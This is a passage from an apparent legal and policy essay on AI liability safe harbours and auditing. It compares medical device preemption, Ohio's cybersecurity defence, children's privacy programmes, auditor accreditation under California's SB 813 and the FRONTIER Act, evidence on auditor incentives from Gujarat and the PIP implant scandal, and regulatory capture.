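Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed, probably because of a faulty wire. The FDA had cleared the wire but told the manufacturer, Medtronic, not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of its safety. Medtronic still argued that Lohr's suit was blocked by a 1976 federal statute, which forbids states to impose safety requirements for devices that differ from or add to the federal requirements. The court let Lohr sue because the FDA had checked whether the wire was equivalent to older ones, not whether it was safe.

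Charles Riegel's catheter, which had full approval, burst in his coronary artery in 1996 after his doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres. The label set a limit of eight and advised against using the catheter in patients like him. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the same clause blocked the family's claims, so no jury decided whether the catheter or the doctor was at fault. A verdict that Medtronic should have made a safer catheter would have added a state requirement to the design the FDA had approved.

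Justice Scalia defended this result by arguing that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it saved, while the FDA has to weigh both. For example, the FDA had approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. Like Geistfeld's argument, his reasoning supports deferring only to a reviewer who has compared a product's benefits with its risks.

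Justice Ginsburg dissented. She pointed out that Congress had passed the 1976 statute to protect patients better after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to 16 deaths by mid-1975. Congress had not set up a compensation scheme for people injured by approved devices, though it later did so for vaccine injuries. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel's view that even the most thorough review can miss dangers that emerge in use.

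Justice Stevens agreed with the majority's reading of the clause but thought Congress hadn't foreseen its effect. The ruling came 32 years after Congress passed the clause. An AI law that overrides state safety requirements could also give developers immunity from injury suits without Congress intending it, and this might not become clear for decades.

Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules. If Calder's hospital agent had full approval on these terms, the dead patient's family could sue over a change Calder made without permission, but not over the comparison test, because the reviewer hadn't required it.

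The protection can continue after regulators approve a corrected design. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) describes a case in which the FDA had approved a newer version of a device that fixed a short-circuit fault. The court still blocked a claim over the older version because the FDA hadn't withdrawn that version's approval.

### What happened when the lawsuits stopped

*Riegel* barred many patients' claims over fully approved devices but left similar claims over cleared devices intact, so researchers can compare the two groups. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that large-scale litigation over fully approved devices fell after 2008 relative to litigation over high-risk cleared devices.

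They also measured how litigation affects new products. Companies that were sued at some point applied to market a new device in the affected category in about 37% of the years when no lawsuit was under way. During litigation, which typically lasted seven years, the figure was about 40% lower, at roughly 22%. The slowdown was about half as large among companies that sold the same type of device but weren't sued. Applications recovered within about two years of the litigation ending, and neither patenting nor applications for other types of device slowed down.

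The delay may partly reflect a fear that juries will treat a safer redesign as an admission that the old design was defective. AI developers could face the same problem whenever they repair a model after someone has sued. A legislature could address this by limiting the use of repairs as evidence, which would harm victims much less than immunity would.

Lawsuits also appear to have made devices safer. When a company launched a new device during or after litigation, a smaller share of the problems that hospitals and manufacturers reported with it involved injury or death. Defendants also filed more safety patents during the litigation. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have avoided using the newer devices on their sickest patients.

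None of this directly measures whether approved devices became more dangerous after *Riegel*. If lawsuits push companies towards safer designs, removing them should weaken that push, but the FDA's review and the fear of bad publicity may make up for some of the loss.

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that FDA approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones after *Riegel* gave manufacturers more protection from lawsuits. That fits Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory that protection brings more products to market. The increase alone doesn't show whether patients benefited, because the additional devices could be valuable treatments that companies had been afraid to sell, or companies could have become less worried about injuring people.

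Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with liability shifting to them from manufacturers. In the AI equivalent, a hospital would face more of the lawsuits over Calder's agent. The hospital might then supervise the agent more closely, which would be useful, but it couldn't repair faults inside the agent.

From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device report many problems to a database that the public couldn't see. The database received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo also found that more public reports about a device made litigation more likely, but more hidden reports did not. A law that keeps AI incident reports secret could therefore prevent many lawsuits even if it contained no safe harbour.

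### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

Ohio's legislature offered companies protection without requiring advance review. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a company that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defence if it kept and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised industry framework. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity* counts ten such frameworks. The defence covers tort claims but not claims for breach of contract or of another statute.

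No auditor has to approve the programme, so the company can't be sure that it qualifies until someone sues. According to KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, whether a programme "reasonably conforms" will probably be a factual question in most cases, so a company may have to go through much of a trial to find out. The Akron Legal News points out that the law doesn't specify the defence's effect at trial. The law's sponsor, state senator Kevin Bacon, expected courts and later legislation to deal with such weaknesses.

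An accredited auditor could decide in advance whether a company's cybersecurity programme was adequate, but customers whose data was stolen would then be unable to try to prove, as they can in Ohio, that the programme was poor.

Companies don't have to register to use the defence, so there is no count of how many rely on it, and no court ruling on its strength seems to have attracted much notice. Other states copied the idea anyway. Utah adopted an affirmative defence in 2021 but denies it to a company that knew of the threat and didn't act within a reasonable time. Iowa followed in 2023. In 2025 Texas chose a weaker version that shields businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages but not other damages. Connecticut had already given companies generally a similar protection.

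Utah's exception would be valuable in an AI law because it would deny Marlow protection in the earlier example, where Marlow put off repairing its safeguards until after a product launch. Marlow would probably keep its protection under the SAFETY Act.

### Children's privacy programmes

The children's privacy programmes are organised most like the AI proposals. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. A company can join a private programme that the FTC has approved. The programme must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rules do, review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break its rules. The FTC treats members that follow the programme's rules as complying with the FTC's rules.

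The FTC has approved seven of these programmes since 2001, and two of them were later faulted for reviewing too little. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, including one for children's sites, of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each missed review, and kept its approval. Three years later it paid New York another $100,000 over poor checks for tracking software on children's websites.

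In 2021 FTC staff warned Aristotle International that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough. Aristotle withdrew, and that August the FTC removed it from its list of approved programmes. The FTC had approved Aristotle's programme nine years earlier, and it was the first to be removed.

The skipped reviews went on for about seven years before the FTC brought its case, which suggests that an agency can't rely on the auditors it approves to report their own failures. The FTC tightened its rule in 2025, and programmes must now publish their member lists and give the FTC more information.

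These failures did limited damage to people's legal rights, because approval mainly protects companies from the FTC. Parents can't sue under the 1998 act, whether or not a company has joined a programme. They may be able to sue under state privacy law, since a federal appeals court held in *Jones v. Google* that the act doesn't block state claims consistent with it.

### Who reviews, and what victims keep

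| Approval | Reviewer | What the reviewer examines | What victims can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act certification | DHS | Whether the product works and is safe | Sue the attackers, or the seller if it deceived DHS |
| Full device approval | FDA | Safety and benefits, in detail | Sue the manufacturer for breaking FDA rules, or sue the doctor |
| Device clearance | FDA | Similarity to an older device | Bring most ordinary claims |
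| Ohio's cybersecurity defence | Nobody in advance | Nothing until someone sues | Dispute the defence, or sue under a contract or another statute |
| Children's privacy programme | A private body the FTC approves | Compliance with privacy rules, once a year | Bring any state claims they already had |

Ball's plan and the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have private bodies review developers, as in the children's privacy programmes, and give developers protection from lawsuits closer to that of the SAFETY Act. None of the existing regimes described here combines the two. In those regimes, approval by itself blocks injured people's claims only when a government agency, rather than a private body, has examined the product.

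Representative Liccardo's bill is closest to full device approval, because a federal body would grant an exemption from state liability. But that body would choose the safest models partly by comparing them with each other, and in *Lohr* the Supreme Court found comparison with other products too weak to block state lawsuits. Illinois's SB 3444 resembled Ohio's law, except that it would have let a developer write its own framework, while Ohio requires a company's programme to conform to one written by somebody else.

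Developers who want the protection that device manufacturers have would also need to accept a comparable review. A 1,200-hour review would take one person 30 weeks at 40 hours a week. A team of 30 could finish in a week, but Marlow might have its next update ready by then. Marlow would be tempted to argue that each new version is substantially equivalent to the last one, and the FDA's experience suggests that this might happen often. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent to older ones and gave full approval to 32.

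## Accrediting auditors and keeping them independent

A safe harbour would let auditors affect whether injured people can win a lawsuit, so a legislature has to decide which auditors qualify and who checks that they do the work. Reviewers have failed to do so before. The privacy certifier TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 reviews and kept its federal approval, and QinetiQ signed off the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft without reading the reports behind it.

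When Northgate applies for accreditation, the agency has to decide whether Northgate's staff are competent, what a developer must let them see, and which ties to AI companies would disqualify them. The agency also needs rules on Northgate's fees, the contents of its written opinion, and the grounds for revoking its accreditation.

No agency has yet accredited an AI auditor under the American laws and bills described here, and California's agency has until January 2028 to set its criteria.

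### Two questions for an auditor

A compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, resembles ordinary corporate auditing. Reviewing a safety case means judging whether the framework is good enough. A firm could do compliance audits well without employing anyone who can make that judgment.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, assigns compliance checks and adequacy assessments to different auditors. A developer with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years must hire an outside body every year to check that it complied with its framework. That body needs relevant experience but no licence. A developer with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending must also retain a federally licensed IVO to assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The IVO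 must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to get the findings softened first.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had independent verification organisations (IVOs) check compliance as well as adequacy, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The later version has these licensed experts check only adequacy, which is harder to judge, but a developer that had spent $9bn on AI would never have to undergo their review.

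California will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which is odd because SB 813's audits cover only internal controls. To be designated, an auditor such as Northgate might have to prove that it can review a safety case, but it would then spend its time confirming that developers have the right procedures.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. IAPP's *A View from DC* calls third-party audits the law's main distinguishing feature and describes the licensed auditors in the congressional draft as a dramatic expansion of the idea.

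A legislature that wants to reward safety cases should attach the reward only to an auditor's opinion on adequacy, and it has to define what counts as approval. An IVO's report under the FRONTIER Act lists weaknesses and recommends corrections, but it needn't end in a pass or a fail. Suppose Northgate finds Marlow's safeguards adequate except against theft by employees. If a stolen model then harmed people, Marlow would tell a court that the report was an approval, and the victims would say it was a refusal. For a safe harbour, the auditor would have to give a yes or no on the safety case's top claim and list any conditions.

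### The accreditation rules compared

| | California, SB 813 | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accredits | Government Operations Agency | Consumer protection commissioner | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| How many | No limit | Up to five | No limit |
| Who proposes the methods | The auditor | The auditor, along with its own acceptable levels of risk | The auditor, to meet a risk standard in the bill |
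| Fees | Reasonable market rates, never dependent on the result | Auditor submits its own policy on conflicts of interest | Left to regulations |
| Auditor's right to see records | None in the law | None in the official bill analysis | Everything reasonably necessary |
| Removal when a reviewed model proves unsafe | Not a listed ground | Yes, if the auditor's methods were deficient | Yes, unless the auditor gave adequate warning and the developer ignored it |

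California's law, in the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, lets the developer pay the auditor but requires the auditor to be free of the developer's control. The agency must set up procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its work, keeps poor records or has a conflict of interest that impairs its independence. The law doesn't expressly forbid an IVO from selling advice to a company it audits, although accounting has a well-known example of the danger. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25m for auditing the energy company Enron and $27m for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding its debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

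A separate California measure, AB 1405, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register helps people trace who did an audit, but it isn't accreditation, because an auditor can enrol without the state testing its competence.

Connecticut's rules leave more to the auditor, as Connecticut OLR explains. The commissioner can refuse a lax proposal, but could also approve five bodies that each define acceptable risk differently.

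Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant must submit a plan covering its methods, its staff and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". The second finding will be awkward to make, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked with the companies that build them, and those companies would pay the IVO's fees.

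The bill bars developers from making a compliance auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. It has no such ban for IVOs, whose opinions matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations. The omission may be an oversight and would be easy to fix.

The office that writes those regulations may also lack the money to do it properly. The earlier draft authorised $100m a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than normal civil service salaries, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The introduced bill contains neither provision. If the office can't hire people able to review safety cases, it will have trouble judging which applicants for accreditation are able to do so.

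Meanwhile, developers are choosing auditors without any of these rules. The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but it is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would presumably check.

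Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed compulsory outside testing and evaluators who work inside the AI companies.

### What the auditor has to see

An opinion is only as good as the evidence behind it, and the developer holds nearly all of that evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an auditor has to take on trust. (The paper's contributors include Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about liability. The paper notes that contributing didn't mean endorsing every claim in it.)

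At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mostly about the properties of a particular system. This is the highest level anyone currently reaches. A level 2 auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the developer's statements and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A level 4 auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

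The levels measure confidence in the auditor's answer, whatever the question. Northgate mainly needs records and staff interviews to confirm that Marlow followed its framework. To judge whether the framework is adequate, it also needs to examine the model and the reasoning behind Marlow's estimates.

Northgate could learn quite a lot about the pharmacy assistant from a level 1 review. It could write its own questions about combining drugs, put them to the assistant and count how many the filter misses. But it would still have to take Marlow's word that the version it tested is the one customers will use.

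Auditing the safety case about billion-dollar cyberattacks requires much deeper access. Marlow reports 30,000 tests in which nobody got past its safeguards, but Northgate needs to know whether Marlow also ran batches that went badly. It would want access closer to level 2, including the test logs, private conversations with the testers and records of Marlow's computer use, which might show hours of testing that no report mentions. If Marlow had carefully deleted the bad batches, only a level 4 audit could be expected to detect it, and nobody can yet perform one.

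A legislature could match the legal reward to the level of assurance. A level 1 opinion might be admissible as evidence, and a level 2 opinion might give the developer a presumption of care. Full immunity would make sense only if the auditor could rule out having been deceived, because otherwise a developer could win immunity based partly on its own unverified claims.

Auditors also need a right of access, because otherwise Marlow can show Northgate only what suits it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers now grant confidential access through individual contracts, and can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Developers could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report anything important that it couldn't see.

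Compliance auditors would work under tighter restrictions. A developer could forbid them from taking notes or copying documents. This would protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes would struggle to explain its opinion to a court several years later.

### Few auditors and few customers

Nobody has a reliable count of the bodies that could review a full safety case. A few specialist groups, including METR and Apollo Research, already test models by agreement with developers, but reviewing a safety case involves more than testing the model. Brundage and colleagues list the need for more auditors among the field's most urgent problems.

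The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have expected a shortage of IVOs. The duty to retain one would begin a year after the government first licenses an IVO that can take on a client, and Congress's audit office would report annually on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

Supporters of private auditing expect competition to improve auditors. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) argues that private bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom (2026), which had hoped to become a certifier in California, wants competing verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes and can lose their licences. But competition also lets a developer look for the most lenient auditor.

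Suppose a state accredits five bodies, and each would wrongly approve a particular unsafe product one time in five. If Marlow gets a single review from one of them, the chance of a wrong approval is 20%. If it can quietly try them in turn until one agrees, the chance is:

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

That assumes the five make their mistakes independently. If they all miss the same things, Marlow gains nothing by going to more than one. But in Connecticut it might not need to pay for five reviews, because it could compare the bodies' risk levels and choose the one whose level is easiest to meet.

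Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A simple addition would be to require developers to register each review before it starts and publish the result even if they withdraw. Northgate would then know that three other auditors had already turned Marlow down.

#### When losing a licence is a weak threat

An auditor that could lose its licence has a reason to be honest, and that reason is stronger the more clients it has. Suppose Northgate has *n* clients that pay equal fees. If it refuses to approve Marlow's safety case, it loses Marlow as a client. If it approves a bad case and the agency finds out, it loses its licence and all *n* clients.

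If Northgate has *n* clients and the chance of discovery is *r*, the dishonest approval loses it *r* × *n* clients on average, while the honest refusal loses it one. Honesty is therefore the better business decision only if *r* is greater than 1/*n*. That threshold is 5% with 20 clients and about 33% with three.

Few companies spend $10bn on AI, so an IVO might well have only three clients. The agency therefore shouldn't assume that a threat that works on a large accounting firm will work on a small IVO. However, the IVO may care about its reputation or want to do honest work, and a client won't always leave when the IVO refuses to approve its safety case.

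Accidents won't expose bad auditors of catastrophic risk quickly enough either. Suppose Northgate approves ten models as each having a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. On average, it would take a century for one of them to cause a disaster. Connecticut's rule, under which an auditor can lose approval after a verified model causes harm, suits everyday injuries, such as those caused by bad medical advice. The FRONTIER Act's rule is better for rarer dangers because it treats inadequate safeguards as grounds for revoking a licence even if no disaster has happened, though someone still has to discover that the safeguards were inadequate.

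The bill also protects the licence of an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. That gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing. It could also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, making it hard for the government to tell which ones matter. The developer has to reply to each report but doesn't have to make the repairs. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

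### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

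- The researchers assigned each auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

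Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest under the new one. These firms could measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to, so lack of skill can't explain most of the false reports.

Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

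These results count against any AI law that relies on accreditation alone, because Gujarat's auditors were already accredited. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements, or how much the fixed fee would achieve without either.

Pollution is also much easier to check than a safety case, because two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. With a safety case, honest experts could disagree about whether one successful attempt in 1,000 would lead to a billion-dollar cyberattack, so a conflicting second opinion wouldn't prove that the first auditor had cheated. Repeat checks would work best on the factual parts of Northgate's review, such as whether it read the test logs and whether the filter misses one question in 2,000.

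### The breast implants that TÜV certified

Gujarat's auditors misreported what they measured. The certifier for the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) never looked at the evidence that would have revealed the company's fraud.

PIP made breast implants and sold them around the world. European law required a certifier to approve its quality system, and PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland to do this. PIP had approval for implants with medical-grade silicone but filled many with a cheaper industrial gel. By the time inspectors from the French regulator discovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

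TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always after giving notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. TÜV didn't inspect the company's business records or have the implants tested. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she hadn't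 shown that TÜV had breached its duties. In a 2020 case, the same German court accepted that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients, and sent the dispute back to a lower court.

A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light, an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women.

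The scandal showed that the rules were at fault as well as the certifier. TÜV could argue, often successfully, that it had done what the law required. A careless auditor could make the same argument under an AI statute that requires a review of "the safety case" without specifying any checks. The statute should require Northgate to compare Marlow's claims with records that would be hard for Marlow to fake.

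European law now requires certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit to a device manufacturer every five years. An AI auditor could run unannounced checks much more often and more cheaply. Northgate could open an ordinary customer account and test the pharmacy assistant without telling Marlow, which would show whether customers were getting the approved version with the filter switched on.

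### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Gujarat's random assignment of auditors is the most direct way to prevent auditor shopping. If the agency picks Northgate, Marlow can't threaten to hire another auditor, and in the calculation above Northgate no longer loses a client by honestly refusing approval. None of the American schemes in the table requires random assignment.

Choosing an auditor at random is better than letting the AI developer choose, even with only two candidates. The usual objection to random selection is that developers need specialists. An auditor with expertise in medical chatbots may be useless on cyberattacks, and either field may have only two qualified auditors. The agency could also let a developer reject one candidate for a good reason, such as the auditor's work for a close competitor.

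Limits on other people's legal claims are valuable to a developer, so a scheme that offers them can reasonably require the developer to accept an auditor it didn't choose. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers might refuse to join on those terms. If hardly any join, that would suggest they expected auditors they chose themselves to be more lenient.

Pooled fees would go well with random assignment. Developers would pay the agency, which would pay auditors at published rates. This would remove the auditor's financial reason to please the developer, but auditors would still be tempted to do as little as possible for a guaranteed fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. California's ban on paying for a favourable result is sensible but doesn't address the main problem, since Marlow can pay Northgate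 an ordinary market fee this year and hire a more agreeable auditor next year.

Rotation is less promising. Changing auditors regularly, as European law requires for listed companies' accounts, brings in people who may notice what their predecessors missed. It also gives an auditor less reason to keep a client happy, because the client will soon leave anyway. But a new auditor needs months to learn how the developer works, and may miss more during that time. And in a market with three auditors, Northgate might hesitate to criticise the work of a firm that will soon review Northgate's.

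Re-audits are essential however auditors are chosen and paid, because they make bad approvals more likely to be discovered. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This power is the closest that any of these laws or bills comes to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the Under Secretary would never have to use it. A stronger rule would require a different auditor to repeat part of each review in a random sample every year. With only a handful of IVOs, each should expect a re-audit of at least one client a year.

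The agency would also need someone to oversee the auditors between re-audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

If a legislature could adopt only two of these remedies, the evidence from Gujarat supports having the agency assign auditors and requiring random re-audits. Pooled fees would come next. Rotation adds little once the developer no longer chooses its auditor.

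### Whether victims can sue the auditor

People harmed by an approved system might also want to sue the auditor, as the women with PIP implants did. The threat of being sued could make auditors more careful, and it would matter most where a safe harbour barred claims against the developer.

IAPP reported that the draft Great American AI Act shielded IVOs from liability. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, keeps a liability shield. Under it, an IVO is immune from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, provided it held a licence at the time. It doesn't have to show that it did the assessment properly.

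The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court, and can't demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to get the case dismissed. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines. An IVO that met its obligations under the bill and the government's rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

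Suppose Northgate, as a licensed IVO, knowingly hides a flaw in Marlow's safeguards, and criminals use the model to destroy $1bn of property without injuring anyone. Northgate would keep its immunity, because the exception doesn't cover property damage. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting important facts, but it sets fines only for developers. Northgate could lose its licence, and lying to the government may be a crime under other laws, but the property owners couldn't make Northgate pay for the damage.

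The immunity also protects the wrong kind of decision. It applies to claims for losses from a catastrophe, so it covers an auditor that was too lenient. Northgate would have no immunity if it criticised Marlow's safeguards and Marlow sued over the lost sales, because there would be no catastrophe. An honest auditor probably has more reason to fear being sued by a rich client than by future victims.

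The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the IVOs' licences, duties and access to records but doesn't mention their immunity. The sponsors are now revising the bill, so the shield may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19, 2026 the sponsors outlined changes that would leave stronger state laws in force. They had not released the full text by the end of the month.

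There are reasonable arguments for giving auditors some protection from liability. An IVO with $20m in assets can't pay for a $2bn disaster, so unlimited liability would bankrupt it without compensating most of the victims. The risk could also deter good auditors when there are already too few. Brundage and colleagues support targeted protection for auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow established best practices and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. The FRONTIER Act's immunity isn't limited to auditors who follow such practices.

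A limit on damages would be a better compromise. The law could make auditors liable for carelessness up to, say, $100m and require them to insure for that amount. If an auditor had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing the full sum, the insurance would cost $100,000 a year plus the insurer's costs and profit. A firm charging several million dollars a year could afford that. The insurer would also have a reason to check how the auditor works, because it would be paying for the auditor's mistakes.

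The auditor's shield does less harm in the FRONTIER Act than it would in a safe harbour law, because the bill lets victims sue the developer. If a legislature copied the shield and also gave developers immunity for approved models, people harmed by a careless approval would have no claim against Marlow, because Northgate had approved its model, or against Northgate, because it was licensed.

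## Regulatory capture of the standard and the agency

An honest auditor can't make up for a lax standard. Suppose AI developers persuade the agency to set the limit at a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, instead of 1 in 10,000. Northgate checks Marlow's safety case carefully, finds that the model meets the limit, and approves it. Nobody has cheated, but the approved model could be 100 times as likely to cause such an attack as the stricter limit would have allowed.

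If the developers got that limit to benefit themselves at the public's expense, they captured the standard. People often accuse regulators of being captured, usually with little evidence.

### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because newcomers would soon claim a share of the cash. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways, even though the truck did the same damage to the road in both cases.

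Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". According to an essay in ProMarket, Stigler overstated his case with the words "as a rule".

Carpenter and Moss (2014) require much more proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). An accuser therefore has to show that policy shifted, that the shift harmed the public, and that the industry intended and caused it.

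Regulatory capture is hard to prove. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. He wrote that the railway commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records one lawyer's prediction.

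The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the aims of the statutes Congress has passed. That works when an agency ignores its statute, but less well for a safe harbour, because developers may have shaped the statute itself. If a legislature grants immunity at their request, protecting developers becomes one of the statute's aims.

Some problems resemble capture but need different remedies. If an auditor approves a bad safety case to keep a developer's fees, it has a conflict of interest, though the standard itself may be good. If a developer lobbies for a laxer limit and the agency refuses, the lobbying has failed. If the agency adopts a developer's test because it is the best one available, the agency is relying on industry expertise. This last case is the hardest to distinguish from capture, because a captured agency would also say it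 chose the best test available.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping the problems that policymakers think about), 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. The interviews can help show where to look for capture, but they record experts' judgments and can't establish that any particular rule was captured.

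### Who writes the standard

As of July 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. Two seats were for AI businesses, and the other five were for an academic, an accountant, the attorney general, a representative of civil society and a representative of workers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026).

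The enacted law, whose text GovBuddy reproduces, has no commission. Instead, a state agency convenes working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", so the representatives of workers and civil society have lost their guaranteed place.

The evidence does not establish that this change was capture. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that no seven people could know enough to set standards for every use of AI, and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill. But the committee's analyst suggested working groups as one answer to the Chamber's complaint, and legislators were also trying to avoid duplicating another proposed commission. CalMatters gives no reason for the change in its summaries of the successive versions. The agency has not yet adopted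 any criteria, so nobody can say that they favour industry.

Requiring engineers from competitors is a modest safeguard. Marlow's rivals will object if it proposes a test that only its own model can pass, but they have no such reason to object to a test that everyone passes easily.

NIST, the US standards agency, already works with industry on AI standards. It lists Amazon, Anthropic and Apple as members of its AI consortium, alongside groups such as Apollo Research and Black in AI. These members have access to NIST, but the list doesn't show whose advice the agency takes.

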